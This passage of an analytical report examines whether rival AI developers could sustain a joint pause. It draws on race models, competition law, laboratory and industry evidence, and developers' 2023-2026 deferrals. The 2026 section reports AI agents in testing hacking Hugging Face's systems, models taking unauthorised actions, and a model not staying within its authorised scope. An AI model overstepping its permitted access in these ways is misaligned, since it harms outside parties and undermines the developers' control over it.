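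AI developers differ in a similar way, since a newcomer has no sales to lose. But this difference only gives some firms a reason to delay, and doesn't support joint waiting. The firms in Novy-Marx's model invest in turn, starting with those that have the least to lose. The incumbents can wait because the newcomer's project doesn't destroy their opportunities. That would no longer hold if the newcomer could gain a permanent lead.

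### Numbers and danger in the AI models

The first well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), linked the number of competitors to the danger. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and the more safety it has given up, the more likely a disaster is.

Suppose the teams can see each other's skill, each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and skill varies as much as the speed a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The leading team can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With more teams, the gap between the best two tends to be smaller, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67 per cent with two teams to 83 per cent with five and 91 per cent with ten. If each team considers a rival's victory only half as bad as a disaster, the figures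 are 42, 67 and 82 per cent.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Fudenberg and Koh note that the race in this model happens all at once, so the teams have no chance to observe and respond to each other. The model therefore can't show whether a pause would last.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, examines how market structure affects the race. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI is more likely to cause a disaster if it arrives. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on the size of the market. The paper concludes that mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves and the entry of a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances.

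In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about larger groups of firms. They argue that their ceiling on how far firms will race applies to any number of firms, if all can see each other stop. Each time a firm stops, the two-firm argument applies again to those still racing, until only one is left, and it prefers to stop too. The argument fails if one firm is unwilling to stop.

The argument also assumes that the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that the result could reverse if firms close behind the leader add to the danger. A firm that stopped would then make the race less dangerous for the others and might encourage them to keep going.

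### How long a head start lasts

The *Racing to the Precipice* model also suggests that developers can use their lead to be cautious while an outsider continues, as long as their pause is shorter than the time the outsider needs to catch up. If the leaders are 6 months ahead at their usual pace, an outsider advancing at that pace catches up after they have paused for 6 months. The table gives the catch-up time in months for other cases.

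| Lead | Leaders stop, outsider at their old pace | Leaders slow to half pace, outsider at their old pace | Leaders stop, outsider 50% faster | Leaders slow to half pace, outsider 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 8 | 12 |

The outsider may advance faster than the leaders did, because it can copy published methods and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. It may slow down if the leaders stop releasing models. Because restarting takes time, leaders who want to stay ahead have to begin before the outsider catches up. If they have a 6-month lead, the outsider advances at their old pace, and restarting takes 2 months, they can pause for about 4 months.

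An outsider can make waiting unprofitable even without overtaking the developer. In the earlier example of a $9 billion model with a 15 per cent chance of a flaw, a three-month wait for safety tests had a net gain of about $370 million for a developer without rivals. Suppose that an outsider is catching up during those three months but is still behind when the tests end, and that each month of lost lead costs the developer $100 million. The net gain falls to about $70 million. At $150 million a month it is negative, so the developer would not wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors.

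An outsider who is catching up also gives the waiting developers a common deadline. If both know that the pause has to end in June, each has a reason to restart in May, so preemption becomes a danger again. The matching strategy from the pacing model would help prevent this.

The lead over outsiders is easy to mismeasure. The most visible outsiders publish their models' weights, so an obvious measure is how many months a downloadable model takes to match the score of the best closed one. This leaves out unreleased models on both sides. A single average can also hide differences between skills. An outsider might be a year behind in general ability but only a few months behind in cyberattacks, and the cyberattack gap would matter more for a pause meant to prevent such attacks.

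A lead measured in months is also less informative when the pace of progress is changing. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. An outsider moving at the older pace would need six months to close a gap that a developer opened in three months at the faster pace.

The lead also determines how long a pause can protect anyone. If only the most advanced developer creates danger, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a pause by the leaders prevents new risk until the outsider passes them. After that, the pause helps only if the leaders used it to make AI safer and the outsider adopts what they learned. If the outsider publishes its model's weights, anyone can obtain a system as capable as those the leaders are holding back, and the leaders lose much of their reason to wait.

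### Rivalry between the United States and China

Some outsiders are beyond the reach of any agreement between companies in one country. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two players whose economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. But if they choose only once, each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do.

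Root then adds destabilising "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and finds that all three make the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because rivals who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation by responding to each other's moves. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root includes shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of the technology to others. Abraham and colleagues also find that a large enough shared danger can make restraint stable. Neither result shows that governments believe the danger is that large.

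Sabotage also complicates the comparison between the lead and the pause. A leader could lengthen its lead by slowing its rival through cyberattacks or, much less aggressively, limits on chip exports. In the table above, cutting an outsider's speed from 150 to 100 per cent of the leaders' old pace extends the pause from 4 months to 6. But a rival under attack would have less reason to believe the leader had stopped, and might hide more of its work.

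### Trading technology for restraint

The alternative is to make joining worthwhile, as in Stafford and Trager's pact, which trades shared technology for restraint. Money would not work as well. A state could take a single large payment and go on racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the other state was too far behind to threaten it, and the other state would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the weaker state close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

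The size of the gap matters for the same reason. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade another state not to compete if that state is far enough behind. When ordinary advances are valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high, the leader makes a deal only if the weaker state is close enough to force one. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

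Stafford and Trager's precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, although Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this restraint and that some critics think civilian assistance spread weapons technology. Separating civilian from dangerous uses may be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because a better training method could improve both a medical model and a dangerous one.

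*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies a similar idea to companies. An intermediary arranges deals in which AI labs share computing power and data, and charges them a fee that covers the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress these deals allow. A lab that tries to bypass the intermediary loses access to later deals. The paper concludes that honest participation is each lab's best choice if direct deals are costly to arrange and verify and sharing is worth much more than the fee.

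Exclusion is a weak threat to a lab that already has plenty of chips and data, and such a lab is also the outsider most able to break a pause. According to the paper, the scheme also has to begin before capabilities advance too rapidly. Unlike a pause, the scheme would give developers more resources, so its effect on safety depends heavily on whether anyone can calculate the right fee.

### Competition law and the incumbents' advantage

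An agreement among competitors to delay their products closely resembles a cartel. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to wait has made no agreement, even if it expects its rivals to wait too. Tacit joint waiting therefore carries less legal risk than a written pact. A public offer to pause if others do is harder to classify, because enforcers could treat it as an invitation to collude.

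Good intentions are not much of a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers had to avoid competing on price because doing so would lead to unsafe buildings. A 1969 case shows why courts might also be suspicious of agreements to go slowly. The Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled.

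European Union law is somewhat more flexible. It prohibits agreements that limit technical development, but allows exceptions for those that promote progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must also be indispensable and must not eliminate competition. Sharing the results of safety tests might meet those conditions, but a pause by every leading developer would be less likely to meet the condition on competition.

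There are several ways to lower the legal risk:

- A government could order the pause, so that the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing among themselves.
- The US Justice Department could say in a business review letter that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though customers or competitors could still sue.
- The US government could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims if the agreement serves national defence.
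- Legislators could write a new exemption limited to specified safety steps.

The main objection to any exemption is that joint restraint protects the companies that are already ahead, which keep selling their current models while nobody launches a better one. The investment models support this concern. In the upgrade example, two developers earned more by waiting together even though the upgrade posed no danger, so companies' support for a pause doesn't show that it makes people safer. The conflict between safety and competition is greater in the market-structure model, where mergers could reduce the risk of disaster but give the remaining firms more power over prices.

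An exemption could limit this problem if it covered only models above a stated level of capability, expired on a fixed date and required an outside evaluator to confirm that safety work was under way. It could also leave developers below that level free to catch up. That would answer much of the objection about incumbents, but the lead that made the pause feasible would shrink as the others caught up.

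## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

No published experiment seems to have let rivals choose between waiting together for safety evidence and gaining by moving first, which is the central choice in a joint pause. Researchers have tested parts of that choice separately, in laboratories and in industries where waiting is also valuable. A few recent experiments are set in an AI race, but waiting doesn't reveal anything about safety in any of them.

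### Waiting without rivals

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, tested whether people find the trigger given by McDonald and Siegel's formula. In the experiment, detailed in their working paper *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007), each of 69 students played 80 paid rounds alone. A line on a screen showed a project's value, which started equal to its cost and moved up or down five times a second. The student could invest once, at any moment, and earn the value minus the cost. But the opportunity could vanish at any moment, after half a minute to a minute on average, and a student who had not yet invested then earned nothing.

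Each student faced one of four combinations of volatility, growth and risk of vanishing. The table gives the project value at which they should have invested and the average value at which they did, both as multiples of cost.

| Treatment | Predicted trigger | Observed trigger | Observed margin over cost, as a share of the predicted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.18 | 1.18 | 102% |
| Medium A | 1.49 | 1.32 | 64% |
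| Medium B | 1.50 | 1.34 | 68% |
| High | 1.80 | 1.61 | 75% |

The observed figures correct for the 56 per cent of rounds in which the opportunity vanished before the student invested. In many of those rounds the student was waiting for a higher value, so leaving them out would make the students look more impatient than they were.

The students waited longer when waiting longer was optimal in theory, but usually not long enough. They responded to differences in volatility and in the risk of the opportunity vanishing about two thirds as strongly as predicted. By the last 20 rounds, their triggers were approaching the optimal ones.

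The students also lost little by investing too early. According to the formula, somebody who always invested at the average trigger observed in the three harder treatments would lose only 2 to 6 per cent of the best expected payoff. The students probably lost somewhat more, because their triggers varied. Such small losses are hard to notice, which may be why the students took so long to correct their mistake.

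Oil companies have more at stake, and they seem to time their investments well. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, compared drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected, inferred from the market in 18-month oil futures. The companies responded to changes in expected volatility by about as much as the theory prescribes, and ignoring those changes would have cost them a significant amount. Expected volatility also explained their drilling better than measures of past volatility did, so they appear to have considered what they might learn by waiting. This is the best evidence that the value of waiting changes real investment by roughly the right amount.

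In both studies, information arrived whether or not anybody paid for it, whereas somebody has to pay for a safety test to get its results. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people choose between options of uncertain value either at once or after gathering more information. Participants gathered too much information when it was costly and too little when it was cheap, and so lost 10 to 25 per cent of their potential payoffs. A developer that made the same mistakes would skip cheap tests that were worth running and continue expensive ones for too long, so it would gain less from a pause than the models assume.

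### What rivals do to timing

The follow-up experiment, *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010), offered the same kind of project to three people at once. The first to invest got the project's value minus their own cost, and the other two got nothing. The 2008 working paper describes 600 of these contests among 72 students, who faced new rivals in every round. Each student knew only their own cost, which the software drew at random between 50 and 80. The students also played rounds alone for comparison.

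The next table gives the predicted triggers. A student investing alone faced one of two settings, which differed in the project's growth and its risk of vanishing.

| Investor's cost | Alone, first setting | Alone, second setting | With two rivals, either setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | At most 60 |
| 65 | 98 | 117 | At most 70 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 |

The theory predicts that, at a cost of 65, rivalry removes at least 85 per cent of the margin that an investor would otherwise wait for. The students invested at much lower values when they had rivals. The difference between the settings changed their timing when they were alone but had no significant effect when they competed, as the theory predicts. The student with the lowest cost usually invested first.

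The students also seem to have added about the same margin whatever their cost, which is a simpler rule than the theory recommends. They lost very little by doing this. People can therefore get close to the predicted outcome of a preemption race without doing the difficult mathematics.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that rivalry erodes the value of waiting, but it could not show whether rivals would wait together. Once a student invested, no rival could follow, and in the upgrade example joint waiting also collapsed if the developer left behind could never follow. The students also had new rivals in each round, so they could not respond later to a rival who had invested early.

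Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, looked for the same erosion among property developers, who can build on a site or leave it as it is. The study covered 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, the probability that a developer would invest fell by 13 per cent, the same effect as a 9 per cent fall in prices. But having more potential competitors nearby cancelled the delay caused by idiosyncratic risk, which affects one project rather than the whole market.

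Bulan and colleagues argue that this pattern supports real options theory over the simpler explanation that developers dislike risk. A developer who merely disliked risk should still dislike it with competitors nearby. But the evidence is weaker than a laboratory result, because sites that attract many competitors may differ in other ways that encourage building.

Competition does not cancel the response to every kind of uncertainty. In Grenadier's model, even firms with very many rivals wait longer when industry-wide demand is more uncertain. An AI developer's doubt about a flaw in its own model is closer to idiosyncratic risk, while doubt about the safety of a method that every developer uses is closer to market-wide risk. If the distinction carries over to AI, rivalry would weaken a pause for testing one company's model more than a pause over a danger they all share. That is a guess, since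 neither study examined safety.

### Waiting for a neighbour's well

Offshore oil exploration is the closest industrial parallel to developers who hope to learn from a rival's release. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1980. A typical sale included more than a hundred tracts of about 5,000 acres each, in areas that nobody had explored.

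A company that drills one of these tracts learns whether it contains oil, and its neighbours learn something about their own tracts. This information is valuable because tracts vary so much. Hendricks and Porter report that the standard deviation of the logarithm of revenues on productive tracts was about 1.5, so a tract one standard deviation above the middle earned about 4.5 times as much as one in the middle. Each company therefore has a reason to let another drill first, and Hendricks and Porter model the result as a war of attrition.

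The companies could have cooperated, for example by sharing the cost of one well and learning from it together. Hendricks and Porter find that models in which each company acts for itself predict the drilling reasonably well, and better than models of cooperation. This result supports the prediction that firms hold back to learn from each other, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that firms that benefit from the same information will cooperate to produce it. An earlier version of the paper (1993) discusses why the companies might have failed to cooperate and what they could have gained from cooperating.

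People also play wars of attrition much as the theory predicts when researchers control the payoffs. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market waited for each other to leave. The less efficient firm tended to leave first, and firms left at close to the predicted times. However, the contests did not involve waiting to learn from a competitor.

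The oil evidence also comes from a setting where waiting is unusually safe, because a company with a lease doesn't risk a rival drilling on its tract. A later study of onshore wells, *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, is designed around wells for which moving first brings little advantage, because in most industries researchers can rarely separate learning from other strategic motives. Frontier AI developers have reasons both to wait and learn and to move first, and the oil studies cannot show which would be stronger.

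### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 341 people recruited online. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and nobody knew in advance when it would end. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players shared if they were level. But a winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

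Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. People's general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

The rules of the game may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize. After allowing for the risk of losing everything, that player can expect about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 99 if it is 90 per cent. The gain from moving first was therefore large in both groups, and the experiment does not show that people would ignore danger if that gain were smaller.

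The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han read this as evidence that unsafe conduct spreads between competitors. Players were also more likely to switch back to Safe after their opponent had played Safe, so their behavior resembles the matching strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This gives some support to the idea that people respond to a violation without racing forever.

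The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often only if both players had just chosen Safe, and this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for their first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han did not preregister predictions of any of these patterns. The paper is also inconsistent about the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk. One caption describes this group as the safest, but the regressions point towards more Unsafe choices.

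More importantly for a joint pause, no player could stop, and players learned nothing about the danger by choosing Safe. They knew the maximum risk from the start, and each risked only their own payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han say future experiments should test monitoring and coordinated slowdown, among other things.

Role-playing games give players more freedom but are much less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams representing governments and technology companies decide how to develop AI and can take almost any political action they think of. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of three senior facilitators after 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination between actors with strong incentives to compete. They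 also saw teams steal model weights or secret methods very often. Such theft would make it harder for a paused developer to keep its lead.

These impressions are weak evidence that coordination works. The facilitators decided the outcomes of the players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI system was, and they used the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Other facilitators might have let uncoordinated teams succeed more often.

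### Language models as players

Researchers can run many more games if AI models play them. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to offering players a choice to pause. In each round, every player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking while the others do nothing, second best if nobody attacks, third best if everyone attacks, and worst if attacked while doing nothing. Four language models played 320 games, 80 under each set of conditions.

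| Conditions | Games that ended in an attack | Average number of peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% | 0.02 |
| The same, with three players | 81% | 0.5 |
| The same, but players know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| The same, with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Restraint was rarer with a third player, partly because each extra player is another chance for somebody to attack. When players knew when the game would end, restraint collapsed completely, usually long before the last round. A pause with a fixed end might be less fragile, since developers who waited until the end could then release tested systems, whereas these players gained nothing special by reaching round ten.

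The figures also imply that nearly all the attacks in the basic game came in the first round. Players who got past it almost always went all ten rounds without an attack. Starting to wait was much harder than continuing, at least in a game where nothing changed from one round to the next. A pause in which test results steadily reduce the value of further waiting would not have the advantage of constant conditions.

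The number of first-round attacks fell by about a third when messaging was allowed, even though players could not read each other's messages until the second round. The models must therefore have been reacting to the prospect of communication or to the changed instructions, not to anything their opponents had said. The result is poor evidence that reassuring statements between developers would sustain a pause.

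In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race that Fernández Domingos and Han designed. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figure was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Adding competitors had no consistent effect in races with three to five players.

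The models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described their role. In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 6 per cent of the time when it was leading and had a cautious persona, and 63 per cent when its persona was the most tolerant of risk. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a round would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. More capable models may do better, but a model's choice in such a game does not show that it has weighed the payoffs. These experiments are more useful for finding ideas to test on people than for predicting what a developer would do.

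### How far the evidence carries over to frontier AI

The studies provide fairly good evidence that people and companies delay when waiting is valuable and that rivals make them hurry. The oil lease evidence also supports the prediction that firms wait to learn from each other when moving first brings little advantage. None of this establishes how large either effect would be in frontier AI.

The students' results may not carry over to AI developers, partly because developers get less practice. The students needed about 60 rounds to approach the best trigger. A developer with four major releases a year would need 15 years to make as many decisions, and the technology would have changed a great deal by then.

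The students also got much better feedback than AI developers would. After investing, they could keep watching the value move and see what they would have earned by waiting. Oprea and colleagues found that students reacted reliably when they learned they had invested too early, but on average reacted more strongly to missing an opportunity. A developer that releases early may never learn what another month of testing would have found, whereas one that waits can see its rival's sales immediately. Developers might therefore learn more from experience about what they lose by waiting than about what they gain.

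Texas oil companies could also look up a market forecast of volatility. AI developers have no comparable market measure of how uncertain a model's safety is, so two of them could disagree widely about what waiting is worth. A student could lose a few dollars and an oil company the cost of a well, but neither could cause a disaster that also ruined its competitors. We therefore can't learn from these studies whether a shared catastrophe would make rivals more careful.

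Joint waiting could be easier for frontier developers than the evidence on competition suggests. There are only a few of them, so the same companies face each other repeatedly, unlike the students in the preemption experiment.

No one has yet tested the most important prediction, that rivals who would otherwise race will wait together once the net gain from waiting exceeds the first-mover gain. The predictions that faster detection of a violation helps a pause survive and that a modest improvement in safety tests might not change anyone's behaviour are also untested. An experiment could begin with the two payoff tables from the first example, which differ only in the value of waiting. Pairs of players would decide repeatedly whether to keep waiting for a test result, and the researchers could then vary the test's accuracy and how soon each player learned that the other had moved.

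## What AI developers did from 2023 to 2026

Developers' conduct is a rougher test of that prediction, since there are no controls and the payoffs are unknown. If joint waiting were stable, rivals would hold back when one developer did, and keep holding back as long as they saw it waiting. Between 2023 and 2026, developers often held back a model or halted some training, but it is hard to find a case where one did so because another had.

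### The 2023 letter

In 2022, Anthropic became one of the first AI developers known to

 defer a release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of its AI model Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Anthropic was still waiting, and ChatGPT was already widely known when Claude came out the following March.

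That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders. No major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

According to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because developers had no good use for the extra time. He writes that the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In real-options terms, the value of waiting was close to zero because hardly any relevant evidence would have arrived during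 the wait. The argument is convenient for Amodei's company, which was then trying to catch up, and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause also asked developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, which didn't require better models. But the argument does explain how someone could oppose a pause in 2023 and want to slow down in 2026 without changing his mind about much else.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the same period, tied a joint pause to test results instead of a fixed number of months. It describes four versions. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pauses. The auditor version is a useful comparison for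 2026, when several models behaved badly enough in testing that their developers stopped work.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

By 2026, the written policies of the two best-known developers made their restraint depend partly on what competitors did.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

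Anthropic's rule resembles half of the matching strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model of resumable pauses, because under both a firm that is behind continues at full speed. The matching strategy also has firms wait when they are level, which two developers following Anthropic's rule would not do. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the rule might seldom require anything.

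The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. This response to a rival's early move is far milder and more believable than a threat to race forever. However, the clause applies only to releases, so a rival's secret training would not trigger it. It also includes no promise to be more careful if a rival becomes more careful. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may change.

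In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical Tech Trenches blog post, objects that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, because at least one rival would always refuse. This is a fair objection to a promise that requires unanimity, but a promise that took effect when two or three named rivals joined would be much easier to test.

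### What developers held back in 2026

The table lists the main deferrals of 2026. The last column gives some of the rival releases that fell within each wait.

| Developer and step | Length of the wait | When rivals could know | Rival releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | April | Meta's Muse Spark (8 April) |
| OpenAI: some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Partly by 30 July, in detail on 18 August | xAI's Grok 4.6 (12 August) |
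| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in the summer | 31 August | Probably Grok 4.6 |
| Meta: launch of a Muse model | Not public | By 15 September | Unclear without dates |
| OpenAI: training and most use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | By 25 September; the restart on 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date given | 28 September | Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) |
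| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | 26 October | Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

The longest wait was for Mythos, which Anthropic described in April as too dangerous for the public. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei says Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding the model back. He has an interest in making the loss sound large, but if he is right, rivals knew for about two months that the leader was holding back and used the time to catch up.

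The summer pauses followed failures. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. On 18 August OpenAI said that for two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

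Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then became the second leading lab to reveal a training pause. Anthropic too had discovered that its models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, and it halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks.

The two pauses probably overlapped in August, which was the closest developers came to waiting jointly in 2026. If so, two of the strongest developers held back from some of the same kind of training at the same time, each by its own choice. But OpenAI restarted its largest run three days before Anthropic described its pause, so it had no public way of knowing that a rival was also waiting, and neither company could have made its decision depend on the other's.

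OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after another model under development got limited access to the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the defences OpenAI added after the July attack had proved insufficient. This pause covered much more than the first, including the company's internal use of its most capable models. OpenAI said it resumed training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

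Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into that pause, about three days before OpenAI disclosed it, so Anthropic was not knowingly taking advantage of a rival's pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access, when the pause was public knowledge. Neither release was a defection, because neither company had promised to wait.

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was also shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Meta's delay, which Mark Zuckerberg attributed to safety and security concerns, also seems to have been a decision about its own model.

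Unlike the others, Anthropic's last deferral did not follow an incident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, to gain time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment with human intentions. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay further if necessary. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

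The delay is also unusual because Anthropic disclosed it before it began. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing included the delay among its risk factors and warned that such pauses could leave the company behind its competitors. Rivals could therefore have known in October that Anthropic would not start its next big run in November. None seems to have announced a matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and not a strong source, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

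### How much the waiting delayed

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are so close together. If a typical lead of "a few months" means three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. According to Mathur's article, Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei acknowledged that smaller internal projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

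Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland thinks this matters more. He estimates that keeping to the rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from his group's forecasting model and are very uncertain. They also exclude any gain to Anthropic from better security, which was the main purpose of the six-week delay.

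So the deferral that loses a developer most of its lead is not necessarily the one that delays danger most. This is encouraging for a joint pause, because rivals might find it easier to agree on short delays in using new models for research than on long gaps between training runs, and the short delays might also make them safer. But nobody outside the company can see whether it is keeping such a rule. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt as safety research.

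### What developers said about slowing together

While the companies made these separate decisions, some of their employees were calling for a joint one. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, had 1,171 signatories in one version, all employees of frontier AI companies. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total soon passed 1,200.

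The statement calls on the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. It says that the world may need "the option to buy time" and that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That could help in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

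Amodei went further in his essay of 12 September, writing that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with other governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

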